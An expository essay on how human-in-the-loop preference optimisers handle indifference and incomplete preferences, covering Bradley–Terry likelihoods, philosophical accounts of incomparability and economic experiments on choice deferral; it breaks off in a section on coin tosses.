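# Indifference and incomplete preferences in human-in-the-loop optimisation

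## How a person's judgements guide an optimiser

Human-in-the-loop optimisation is a search in which a program proposes options, a person judges them, and the program uses the judgements to choose the next proposals. It suits problems where people can recognise a good result but can't specify one beforehand. Ou's doctoral thesis, *The Intelligence in the Loop* (2023), lists material design, animation, photo colours and image restoration among the uses. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a user steers an image generator by choosing among the pictures it produces.

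The optimiser is the program that models the person's answers and picks what to show next. Most optimisers need an answer that puts one option ahead of another, or a score that implies such an answer. Sometimes a person can give neither, because they find two options equally good or cannot decide how they compare. Understanding why this causes trouble requires knowing what an optimiser does with an ordinary answer.

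### One round of the loop

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind around a language model that summarises news articles. Four numbers control the summariser. One sets a hard limit on length, another applies softer pressure towards shorter text, and the other two, top-p and temperature, control how random the choice of words is. Participants had to get each article as short as possible while keeping its meaning. They did this by reading and judging summaries, while the optimiser adjusted the four numbers.

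In each round, the program sets the four numbers and the summariser writes a text, or several texts with different settings. The person reads and answers. The program then updates its model of what this person likes and uses it to pick the settings for the next round. It has practically no model at the start, so in this study the first four rounds used settings spread almost evenly over the whole range. From the fifth round, the optimiser chose the settings, and participants could stop as soon as a summary satisfied them. The task ended after twenty rounds at most.

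Twenty rounds can test only a small fraction of the possible settings. Even with only ten possible values for each of the four numbers, there would be 10,000 combinations, and nobody will read 10,000 summaries of one article. The person's time limits the search, and an answer that the program cannot use wastes some of that time.

An optimiser receives only a person's choices and must infer any preferences behind them. Ou distinguishes a preference, which is a state of mind that no one else can observe, from a choice, which is the visible act of selecting something. The person may have no preference when they look at the options, and even when they have one, outside influences can lead them to choose something that does not match it.

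### Searching with a probability model

The usual method for this inference is Bayesian optimisation, a search that keeps a probability model of an unknown score and uses it to choose the next trial. Engineers developed it for cases where each trial takes a lot of time or money and no formula for the score exists. The search starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible score functions. The standard choice is a Gaussian process, which makes similar settings likely to have similar scores, so each trial also gives information about nearby settings. After each trial, Bayes's rule combines the prior with the new observation into a posterior, which gives a best guess of the score at every untried setting and a measure of how uncertain that guess is.

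A second component, the acquisition function, uses the guess and the uncertainty to assign each candidate a value, and the program tries the candidate with the highest value. Practical acquisition functions balance the two, because a program that always followed the best guess would settle on the first decent region it found, and one that always followed the greatest uncertainty would keep exploring without focusing on good candidates.

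The standard form of the method needs a number from each trial, though the number can be noisy. When the trial is a person reading a summary, the number is a rating, and people are not very good at giving ratings. *DT-PBO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method built on decision trees, gives the example of a slice of cake. It is hard to say why its taste should be a 7 and not an 8, but much easier to say that one prefers chocolate cake to carrot cake. Ratings can also drift over a session as the person's idea of a 7 changes.

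Preferential Bayesian optimisation learns from comparisons instead of ratings. González, Dai and colleagues named the method in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017). The program shows a person two options, a pairing the paper calls a duel, and the person says only which one they prefer. Chu and Ghahramani had already fitted Gaussian processes to comparisons in 2005, and Brochu had used such a model in 2010 to help people find settings for graphics and animation software.

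The method assumes that the person's answers in the duels reflect a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The person may not be aware of having such a function, and the program never observes its values. The likelihood is the part of the model that connects utilities to answers, by giving the probability of each possible answer given the options' utilities. It uses probabilities because people are inconsistent, most of all when two options are close in utility.

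### The Bradley–Terry formula

The best-known likelihood for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with a number for each player's strength, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Write u(A) and u(B) for the hidden utilities of two options. Then

P(the person picks A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))].

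If the utilities are equal, the formula gives a probability of one half. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability that the person chooses A is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every utility changes no probability. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the program can learn only how far apart the options are. Some optimisers replace this curve with a very similar one from the normal distribution, and what follows applies to both.

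For example, suppose the program starts with two equally probable hypotheses about a reader, that u(A) is 1 higher than u(B) or that it is 1 lower. The reader picks A. That answer has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so Bayes's rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 73%. A second, independent choice of A would raise it to 88%. A real optimiser does the same calculation over an infinite family of functions, and has to approximate because a Gaussian process combined with this likelihood gives no exact formula for the posterior.

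The probabilities of picking A and picking B always add up to one, which leaves no probability for a third answer. Most optimisers discard such an answer if a person gives one.

To set up the next duel, the program must choose a pair of options, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation chooses a single one. González and colleagues point out that a program that always asks about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict could keep returning to the same pair. If two options have nearly equal utility, the answer stays close to a coin toss however many times the person compares them. They instead measure how uncertain the model is about the probability of a win. That uncertainty shrinks as answers come in, even when the probability itself stays at one half.

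One way to identify the best option found so far is to compute, for each option, the average probability that the person would prefer it to an option drawn at random from the whole range. The option with the highest average is the current best guess. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes the "expected utility of the best option" as a common rule for choosing which two options the person compares next. This rule favours pairs whose better option is expected to have a high utility, whichever of the two that turns out to be.

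### Four relations between two options

Economists and philosophers describe preferences by starting from comparisons rather than numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) follows the usual practice of taking "at least as good as" as the basic relation and deriving the others from it. For any two options A and B, we can ask whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A, which gives four possible combinations of answers.

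| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | How A stands to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Better |
| No | Yes | Worse |
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| No | No | Unranked |

The third row is indifference, which here means a definite judgement that two options are equally good, not a lack of concern. The fourth row is incomparability, where the person is not prepared to affirm either that A is at least as good as B or that B is at least as good as A. A "no" in this row means only that she does not affirm the statement, not that she has found one option to be worse. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four outcomes as the possible replies of an expert who compares two courses of behaviour, taking the list from one that the economists Eliaz and Ok published in 2006.

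Whether the last two rows differ depends on what "equal" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes two theories that Sören Halldén set out in 1957. In one, two things are equally good when exactly the same things are better than each of them and exactly the same things are worse. In the other, two things are equally good whenever neither is better. The second definition is simpler, but it rules out unranked pairs, because any pair without a winner counts as a tie. A program that records every failure to choose as "equal" uses this second definition, usually unintentionally.

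### Completeness and transitivity

Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, the first is at least as good as the second, the second is at least as good as the first, or both. Under this assumption, the fourth row is always empty. Transitivity requires comparisons to carry over from one pair to the next: when A is at least as good as B, it must also be at least as good as any option C that B equals or beats.

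When preferences are both complete and transitive, all the options fit into a single ranking that allows ties, which mathematicians call a total preorder. Without completeness, transitivity still rules out contradictions, but some options are not ranked above, below or level with certain others. The strict name for this structure is a partial preorder, but here "partial order" means any consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

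Economists and decision theorists commonly assume that preferences are complete, but people often manage without this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows that she prefers one to all the rest, and so does not need to rank the other four. Similarly, an optimiser only has to deliver one good design at the end of its search, not a full ranking. During the search, however, it needs comparisons among designs it will eventually reject, because these show where to search next.

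Transitivity has critics too. The best-known counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker who dislikes sugar might call every neighbouring pair equal and still much prefer the first cup to the last. Some people also have preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues observe that no set of hidden scores can reproduce such a circle, so the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for these people.

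An optimiser that assumes each option has a single hidden utility also assumes that the person's preferences are complete. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the person must in principle be able to rank every pair of options or judge it a tie. No amount of data can overturn this assumption.

### Three summaries

Suppose a person is tuning a summariser much like the one Ou and colleagues built. She cares about brevity and faithfulness to the article, and each summary could be marked out of 10 on both. The program has access only to its own four settings and her answers, not to these marks.

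| Summary | Brevity | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 7 |
| A+ | 8 | 3 |

She prefers A+ to A without hesitation, since it is shorter and no less faithful. B scores four marks lower than A for brevity and four higher for faithfulness, and she has no settled rate for trading one against the other, so she cannot rank A against B. She cannot rank A+ against B either, because A+'s extra mark for brevity still leaves her without such a rate.

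Her preferences are consistent and transitive, but incomplete. They form a partial order in which A+ ranks above A, and B is not ranked against either. She is not indifferent between A and B, because if she were, the extra mark would have made her prefer A+ to B. An optimiser that averaged the two marks would give A and B 5 each and A+ 5.5, so it would rank A+ above B, a judgement she has not made.

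Suppose the program now shows her A and B. If the screen offers a forced choice, which accepts only "the first" or "the second" as an answer, she will click on one, and the click will count in the likelihood as evidence that the summary she chose has the higher utility. If the screen also has buttons for "equal" and "I cannot say", she can answer truthfully, but the program then needs rules for what to infer from each of these answers, which summaries to show her next, and whether to return A+ or B at the end if she never ranks one against the other.

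## Four reasons why a person may not choose

A reader who compares summaries A and B may pick neither for any of four reasons. She may be indifferent because she considers them equally good. Her preferences may be incomplete, so that she neither prefers one summary to the other nor considers them equally good. She may be ignorant of information that would settle the comparison. Or she may lack curiosity and not want to read either summary closely or see others.

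An optimiser that receives no choice cannot distinguish these states, yet each calls for a different response. If she is indifferent, the program can record a tie. If she is ignorant, it may help to show her the original article so she can check how faithful each summary is. If she lacks curiosity, a quicker way of comparing the texts may be enough. If she has read everything carefully and still cannot rank A against B, none of these steps will produce a ranking, and the program should probably show her a different pair next.

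Three tests help distinguish the four states. Each changes one thing about the situation and repeats the question. The table gives the expected results for someone in only one of the states.

| State | Improve one option slightly | Supply the missing facts | Make looking further free or better rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | She prefers the improved option | Still a tie | Still a tie |
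| Incomplete preference | Still no ranking | Still no ranking, in many cases | Still no ranking |
| Ignorance | Usually still no ranking | She ranks the pair or calls it a tie | Helps only if looking reveals the facts |
| Lack of curiosity | Usually no change, since she is not looking | Helps only if she takes them in | She may look, and then rank the pair |

The states can also occur together. A reader may be ignorant of two options because she is incurious, and once she looks at them, she may find that she cannot rank them.

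### Improving one option slightly

The earlier example of the three summaries used this test. The reader prefers A+ to A but cannot rank A+ against B, so she cannot have been indifferent between A and B.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, a name that Ruth Chang gave it in 2002. In its general form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
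2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces preference-based versions of the small-improvement argument to the 1950s, when Leonard Savage hinted at one and R. Duncan Luce published another, which he credited to Howard Raiffa. Later philosophers applied the argument to value, meaning which option is better regardless of what anyone prefers. In Joseph Raz's example, a person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one.

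*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of preferences that no utility function can represent. Two friends share a pizza and change its topping only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one likes anchovy more than both and the other likes it less than both. As a pair, they therefore have no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Those two would then be equal, which contradicts the friends' shared preference for pepperoni. *Why Not Subagents?* also argues that a utility function can represent any finite set of preferences without such a trio, in which one option is preferred to another but there is no preference between either and a third, provided that pairs with no preference count as ties.

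The test can mislead if the improvement is the wrong size. If it is too small to notice, an indifferent person will still call the options equal, which may look like incomparability. Asking her to compare A+ with A reveals this problem, because the test works only if she prefers A+. An improvement can also be too large. Raising A's faithfulness from 3 to 7 would make it as faithful as B and much shorter, so the reader could rank the pair without deciding how to trade brevity against faithfulness.

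Trying a range of improvements avoids having to guess the right size. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares an adventurous career with a secure one whose salary varies. The secure career is better if its salary is high enough and worse if it is low enough. Someone with complete preferences switches at a single salary, because if the careers are equal at one salary, any higher salary makes the secure career better. Someone with incomplete preferences cannot rank the two careers over a range of salaries, and a raise within that range still leaves her unable to rank them.

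The argument also relies on transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that someone who is certain that preferences are complete can take the same three premises and conclude that A equals B, that A+ also equals B, and that transitivity therefore fails. The argument persuades only people who have a separate reason to trust transitivity more than completeness.

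The experimental evidence gives little reason for a program that models real answers to assume transitivity. In the first experiments on small-improvement comparisons, Messerli and Reuter found that a significant majority of people violated it. A person who presses "equal" for A and B, and again for B and A+ (a slightly improved A), may therefore mean it both times. She may also have pressed "equal" because she could not rank either pair, and the test alone does not distinguish these two cases.

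### Supplying the missing facts

An ignorant person can give the same three answers as someone with incomplete preferences. Suppose a reader has a complete ranking but has not seen the article, so she cannot judge faithfulness. As far as she knows, B's utility minus A's is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3, so there is a 50% chance that A is better. If an improvement adds 0.5 to A's utility, the chance that A+ is better than B is still only 58%. She is sure that A+ is better than A, but she is hardly more able to rank A+ against B. An indifferent reader is sure that A and B have equal utility, so the same improvement makes her prefer A+ to B.

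The program can distinguish ignorance from incomplete preference by showing the reader the article. If she was unsure only about how faithful the summaries were, she will now rank them or call them equal. The article would not help a reader who cannot say how much faithfulness she would trade for brevity, because she already knows how brief and faithful each summary is.

Some comparisons seem to stay hard however much a person learns. In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz give the example of whether deafness or muteness reduces a person's health more, and argue that neither study nor expert advice will settle it. They treat such cases as evidence that the difficulty is not just a lack of knowledge.

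When facts do not produce a ranking, the conclusion is less secure than when they do, because a relevant fact may still be missing and nobody can list everything that might matter. Even when facts produce a ranking, the person may not have had one before, because information sometimes changes what people want. A reader who finds out that an article concerns a drug she takes may start to care much more about faithfulness than about length, and only then be able to rank A against B. Facts can also remove a ranking. Someone who preferred A for its brevity may discover that it omits an important correction, and no longer know which summary she prefers.

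### Making it easier or more rewarding to look

The philosopher Jane Friedman, in *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013), treats curiosity, wondering and suspended judgement as attitudes towards questions, whereas belief is an attitude towards a proposition. On this account, suspending judgement about which summary is better takes more than having no belief about it, since someone who has never heard of the summaries has no belief either but has not suspended judgement. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Friedman ties suspension closely to inquiry, so that a person who suspends judgement on a question is treating it as open. One objection is that people seem able to suspend judgement on whether the number of stars is even without any interest in finding out.

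Even if the objection succeeds, thinking in terms of questions helps distinguish the four states. A reader who concludes that A and B are unranked has answered the question of how they compare. An ignorant reader has no answer yet and may or may not want one.

Preference and curiosity therefore vary independently. An editor who has compared thousands of summaries may be eager to see more from the same program and still be unable to rank two of them, because she does not know how much of one quality she would trade for another. Another reader may care only about length. His preferences are complete, since he can rank any two summaries or call them equal by counting words, but he may have no wish to see a third.

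A person may also sensibly skip a comparison that would take more time than it saves on average. Suppose the better of two summaries would save a reader four minutes over the worse one, and she has no idea which is better. If she picks blindly, she gets the better one half the time, so comparing them would save her two minutes on average. If a careful comparison takes three minutes, she is right not to bother. If the program highlights the differences and cuts the comparison to one minute, it becomes worthwhile.

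Economists study this trade-off in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims set out in *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003). People can process only so much information, and the theory assumes that they decide sensibly how to use this capacity. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay applied the theory to choices between separate options in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). In their model, each unit of information a person processes reduces her utility by λ. If the options look alike before she attends to them, and she attends as much as is worthwhile, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with every utility divided by λ. If A is worth 1 more than B, she picks A 62% of the time when λ is 2, and 88% of the time when λ is 0.5.

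If a person's answers become more consistent when attention takes less effort, she probably already had a ranking but was not consulting it. Under the formula, an optimiser can learn only the utilities divided by λ from choices alone, so it cannot distinguish a bored reader with a strong preference from an attentive reader with a weak one. Like other models built on utilities, this one cannot represent incomplete preferences.

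In this test, the program should pay people for looking at A and B, and it should pay as much for "equal" or "I cannot say" as for a choice. If it pays for each pair that a person ranks, someone who cannot rank A against B will click on one of them for the money. A person who still gives no ranking when paid for looking may have found the reward too small, so it helps to check whether she opened the article or spent any longer reading.

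### What an unranked pair might be

Some people know the relevant facts, consider A and B carefully and still cannot rank them. Philosophers disagree about how the two options are related in such cases. Most of the debate is about value, but each position has a counterpart for preferences. The positions differ on whether asking the person more questions could ever uncover a ranking.

On Raz's account, there is no ranking of A and B to uncover. It is false that A is better, false that B is better and false that they are equal. Constantinescu (2011) calls this the standard account in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*. Raz calls such options "incommensurable", by which he means "incomparable". In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) reserves "incommensurable" for values with no common unit of measurement, since options can lack a common unit and still have an order.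 For example, a summary with 8 marks each for brevity and faithfulness is better than one with 3 for each, even if the two qualities have no common unit.

Raz's account rests mainly on the small-improvement argument, but he also gives an argument from personal relationships. People are typically indignant if someone offers them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have such a relationship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since anyone who accepted the offer would then be acting against reason. Chang replies that incomparability would have to hold equally in both directions, but the refusal to trade holds in only one. People who would never give up a friendship for money would happily give money for a friendship, if that were possible, which suggests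 that they rank friendship higher, at least up to some very large sum. This is a good reply to the argument from relationships, but it does not affect the choice between the two careers, where neither option has that kind of priority.

Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang observes that the rival accounts all assume only the other three exist. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, yet they do not seem exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Every sculptor in the series, including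 Michelangelo, must therefore be comparable with Mozart. Since none of the usual three relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang concludes that there must be a fourth.

This reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap", so many harmless-looking steps can add up to a false conclusion. This objection is serious because Chang's argument needs the principle to hold at every step.

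Parity may still describe how people think about hard comparisons. Messerli and Reuter report that in some of these cases, people do not consider the options incomparable, and suggest that parity or rough equality fits the results better. Even so, an optimiser might not need to model a fourth kind of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par when it is reasonable to prefer the first and equally reasonable to prefer the second. One person could then prefer A, another could prefer B, and a third could have no preference, without any of them making a mistake.

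Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. For the three summaries, suppose that overall quality is w times brevity plus (1 − w) times faithfulness, and that "better" is too vague to narrow w down further than between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Summary | Quality | Better than B when |
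| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 + 4w | w is above 0.5 |
| A+ | 3 + 5w | w is above about 0.44 |
| B | 7 − 4w | — |

Every value of w gives a complete ranking with A+ above A. But some acceptable values put A+ above B, and others put B above A+. If a statement counts as true only when it holds for every acceptable value, then neither "A+ is better than B" nor "B is better than A+" is true. This reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument, even though each ranking is complete. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues more generally that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

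Broome first defended this view with what he called the collapsing principle. If it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. In his example, a Canberra suburb is to be named after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was greater, the suburb should clearly be named after Exe. The principle implies that a zone in which definitely neither option is better cannot have vague borders. Because most comparisons seem to have vague borders, Broome concluded that they contain no such zone.

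Luke Elson later found a counterexample. He prefers to take his holidays in large countries and does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which is true only if France is definitely large. Applied to France and China, the same reasoning implies that France is definitely not large.

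Broome accepts the counterexample in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, but keeps the view that hard comparisons are vague. One of his remaining arguments is that vagueness allows for degrees. In the table, A+ beats B at every value of w where A does and at some where A does not. An improvement can therefore bring A closer to being better than B without making it definitely better. On Raz's account, A and A+ both fail to be better than B, and explaining why the improvement matters takes further assumptions. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson also defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, arguing that the view explains most of the puzzling features of these comparisons.

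Chang replies, in the same collection as Broome's chapter, that people can settle a vague question by decree. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can agree to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. But someone who cannot choose between investment banking and interior design gains nothing by declaring banking the better career, because she still does not know which to pursue. This seems right about careers. It is less clear for summaries, where a reader might be content to adopt a working rule that brevity and faithfulness count equally.

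The last possibility is that the person has a complete ranking but does not know what it is. Donald Regan defends a similar view about value, on which one of the three usual relations always holds but it is sometimes hard to know which. Applied to preferences, this view offers a direct reply to the small-improvement argument. Suppose that the reader's true value of w is 0.47. She then ranks A+ (quality 5.35) above B (5.12), and B above A (4.88). If she can tell by reflection only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, she will decline to rank B against either of the others. Her answers match the premises of the argument, but only because she is uncertain about her own ranking, in which the small improvement does move A from below B to above it.

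More facts about the summaries cannot test this, because the missing fact is about her. Defenders of incomplete preferences can ask what would make her true value 0.47 rather than 0.46 if no feeling or settled habit of choice distinguishes the two. They can also point to evidence that people's answers depend on the form of the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes an experiment by Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other partly for $250,000. Of the 104 people who chose directly between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people gave the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of these figures favoured the complete clean-up.

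If people were consulting a fixed ranking and making random mistakes, the two methods should have given similar results. A hidden ranking could still exist if one or both methods distort it in a consistent direction, but then someone has to say which method reveals the true ranking, and why. Cailloux and Destercke avoid this problem by saying that a person prefers one option to another, or finds them equal, only if her attitude lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. By this definition, a reader who picks A in the morning and B in the afternoon, having learned nothing in between, has no settled preference between them, even though she gave the program a clear answer both times.

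## How economists detect incomplete preferences

If the reader of the three summaries has to choose between A and B and clicks on A, her click doesn't show whether she prefers A, considers the two equal or cannot rank them. Some economists therefore study a person's choices from many overlapping sets of options, where these three possibilities produce different patterns. Others let people decline to choose, and set the payments so that declining gives information about their preferences.

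### Patterns across menus

Economists call the set of options available on one occasion a menu. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, showed how choices from several menus can distinguish a tie from an unranked pair. The method requires that people can choose more than one option from a menu, to show that they would be happy with any of them. It also assumes that a person chooses every undominated option, meaning every option to which they prefer nothing else on the menu.

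Under this rule, if a person is indifferent between X and Y, she takes both or leaves both whenever both are on the menu. If she cannot rank them, she takes X and leaves Y on one menu, but takes Y from another menu that also contains X. The table applies this rule to the three summaries, for readers who all prefer A+ to A.

| Menu | Considers A and B equal | Cannot rank B against A or A+, takes every undominated option | Cannot rank B against A or A+, chooses only a clear best |
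| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | A and B | A and B | Nothing |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| B, A+ | A+ | B and A+ | Nothing |
| A, B, A+ | A+ | B and A+ | Nothing |

The readers in the two middle columns can't be told apart by their choices between A and B, but they can be when all three summaries are available. The indifferent reader then rejects both A and B, because A+ is better than either. The reader who cannot rank B rejects A but would take B, although she would take A when only A and B were available. This is the small-improvement argument applied to choices instead of statements.

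She takes both A+ and B whenever both are on the menu, so her choices never rank one above the other. But transitivity rules out indifference between them. If she were indifferent, she would prefer B to A, because she prefers A+ to A, and she would not have taken A from the menu of A and B.

The test can show that a pair is unranked, but not that it is tied. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) points out that someone who always takes or leaves two options together might be unable to rank them, because they would make the same choices if the options were tied. Gerasimou's alternative is the rule in the last column, under which people choose only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise put off choosing. Under this rule, they take tied options together and never take either member of an unranked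 pair while the other is available. This difference can be observed only if people are allowed to leave a menu without choosing.

### A small fee for putting off the choice

Gerasimou tested both rules, along with ordinary utility maximisation, in a laboratory in St Andrews between 2019 and 2021. The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants. Each of 282 people worked through 50 menus of two to four pairs and could tick as many pairs as they liked. Half had to tick at least one, while the other half could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

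At the end, the computer drew one of the 50 menus at random, and the person received a pair of cards from it and some cash. Those who took a pair they had ticked earlier received £2.40, and those who switched to an unticked pair received £1.20. Anyone who had put off the choice now had to make it, without any new information, and received £2.10, so the delay cost 30p. People who had ticked everything received a random pair and the full £2.40.

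Gerasimou compared each person's ticks with the predictions of the three models. If a model predicted two pairs and the person ticked only one of them, that menu counted as half a mistake. A model explained a person well if its mistakes totalled no more than 5 over the 50 menus. In the summary published with the final data, Gerasimou (2026) reports that one of the models explained about 55% of people well.

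This 55% combines the 33% of people best described by utility maximisation, which assumes a complete ranking, and the 22% best described by one of the two rules for incomplete preferences. None of the three models fitted the other 45% well. In an earlier version of the analysis, nearly two thirds of the people with incomplete preferences showed the predicted difference between tied and unranked pairs.

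Of the people who could put off a choice, 51% did so at least once, though on only 7.4% of menus. People who could not put off a choice ticked everything on the menu more often (8.5% versus 6.9%), so some of them may have used "all of these" to mean "I cannot decide". A program that offers an "equal" button but no way to decline might record false ties for the same reason.

People who could put off choosing also chose more consistently. Among them, 13% were perfectly consistent with a single ranking in the choices they did make, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Some of this difference is automatic, because a deferred choice cannot contradict any other choice. Gerasimou therefore simulated 10,000 random choosers for each person, using only the menus that person had answered. Almost none were perfectly consistent, so luck does not explain the perfect consistency. But people who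 could put off choosing may have made fewer occasional mistakes simply because they answered fewer menus.

An earlier experiment with headphones, reported in *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern. It also compared forced choice with costly delay, and 35% of the people who could delay did so. Delaying let them examine the headphones, however, so some may have been paying for information. Danan and Ziegelmeyer reported in 2006 that people would pay a little to put off choosing between gambles and sure sums of money until a later session.

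Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that delay has many possible explanations. A person's preferences may change between the two occasions, she may like to keep her options open, or she may expect to learn what she wants by thinking for longer. Gerasimou's rule against new information about the cards does not prevent this kind of learning.

### Payment by estimated preferences

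In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to each compare 50 pairs of simple gambles, without using delays or fees. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb three days later. One gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they did not know how they ranked them.

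A program used these answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid her according to what the estimate implied about gambles she had not compared. It ignored every "don't know". People therefore had a reason to report a ranking when they had one, because it improved the estimate, and to withhold a guess that might distort it. People answered in much the same way under two very different methods of estimation.

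In this experiment, 39% of people said "don't know" at least once, but the group as a whole said it in only 2–3% of comparisons. The people who used the answer gave it about three times in 50 comparisons. The whole group called two gambles equal a little more often than it said "don't know", in 4.5% of comparisons.

People seem to have understood the difference between a tie and "don't know". When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said "don't know". Unranked gambles also tended to be further apart than tied ones. With each gamble's two possible payments plotted as coordinates, the average distance from the $9-or-$11 gamble was 6.3 for unranked gambles and 4.7 for tied ones. For the $14-or-$2 gamble, the averages were 9.2 and 6.0. Summaries A and B are far apart in a similar way.

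The same people also compared these pairs in a forced-choice version, which paid them directly for one of their choices. When they had stated a clear preference in the other version, they reversed it 14% of the time. Pairs with more "don't know" answers also had more reversals, with a correlation of about 0.8. If every reversal indicated a hidden unranked pair, 98% of people would have incomplete preferences, which is probably far too many. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with a complete ranking also reverse their choices when two utilities are close, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

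Forced choices also violated transitivity more often (4.0%) than the strict preferences people stated freely (1.7%). Unranked or tied pairs explain only part of the difference, because they were involved in 29% of the violations but also in 22% of the transitive comparisons.

### Imprecise tastes and imprecise beliefs

Someone may be unable to rank two gambles because she has no exact idea of how likely a verb is, or because she does not know how much risk she wants to take. Economists call these imprecise beliefs and imprecise tastes. They represent them with a set Π of probabilities that seem reasonable to her and a set U of utility functions that might describe her attitude to money. Gamble p is at least as good as gamble q only if

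E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every π in Π and every u in U,

where E_π[u(p)] is the average utility of p when the probability of a verb is π. If some combinations of π and u favour p and others favour q, she cannot rank them.

The $9-or-$11 gamble pays 9 + 2π dollars on average and the $14-or-$2 gamble pays 14 − 12π, where π is the chance of a verb. These averages are equal when π is about 0.36, so a person who cares only about the average, but thinks π could be anything from 30% to 40%, cannot rank the gambles. If she knows that π is exactly one third, the averages are $9.67 and $10. The riskier gamble is then better if only the average matters, but the safer one is better if each doubling of the payment is worth the same to her (logarithmic utility). If her attitude to risk is not settled between these two, she still cannot rank the gambles.

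Nielsen and Rigotti found that tastes mattered more than uncertainty about the odds. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "don't know" to at least one comparison, compared with 36% of those who were sure. They then told about 300 new people the exact odds, and 37% still answered "don't know". So more information about the odds would have helped few of these people rank the gambles.

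In another part of the study, people also answered "don't know" when they lacked information. The researchers hid some payments from 200 new participants and wrote others as long formulas. When both gambles paid $14 in one case and different unknown amounts in the other, 36% said "don't know". About half did when payments were written as formulas. Overall, 76% gave this answer at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as evidence that people are willing to say when they cannot compare options.

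### Coin tosses and bets on shapes

Other economists let people leave the choice to chance, but someone may do so because she prefers a coin toss to either option. Suppose she can bet that the left shape is larger or that the right one is, and she has no idea which is. A coin toss between the two bets wins exactly half the time, so she may prefer it to either bet if she dislikes unknown odds.

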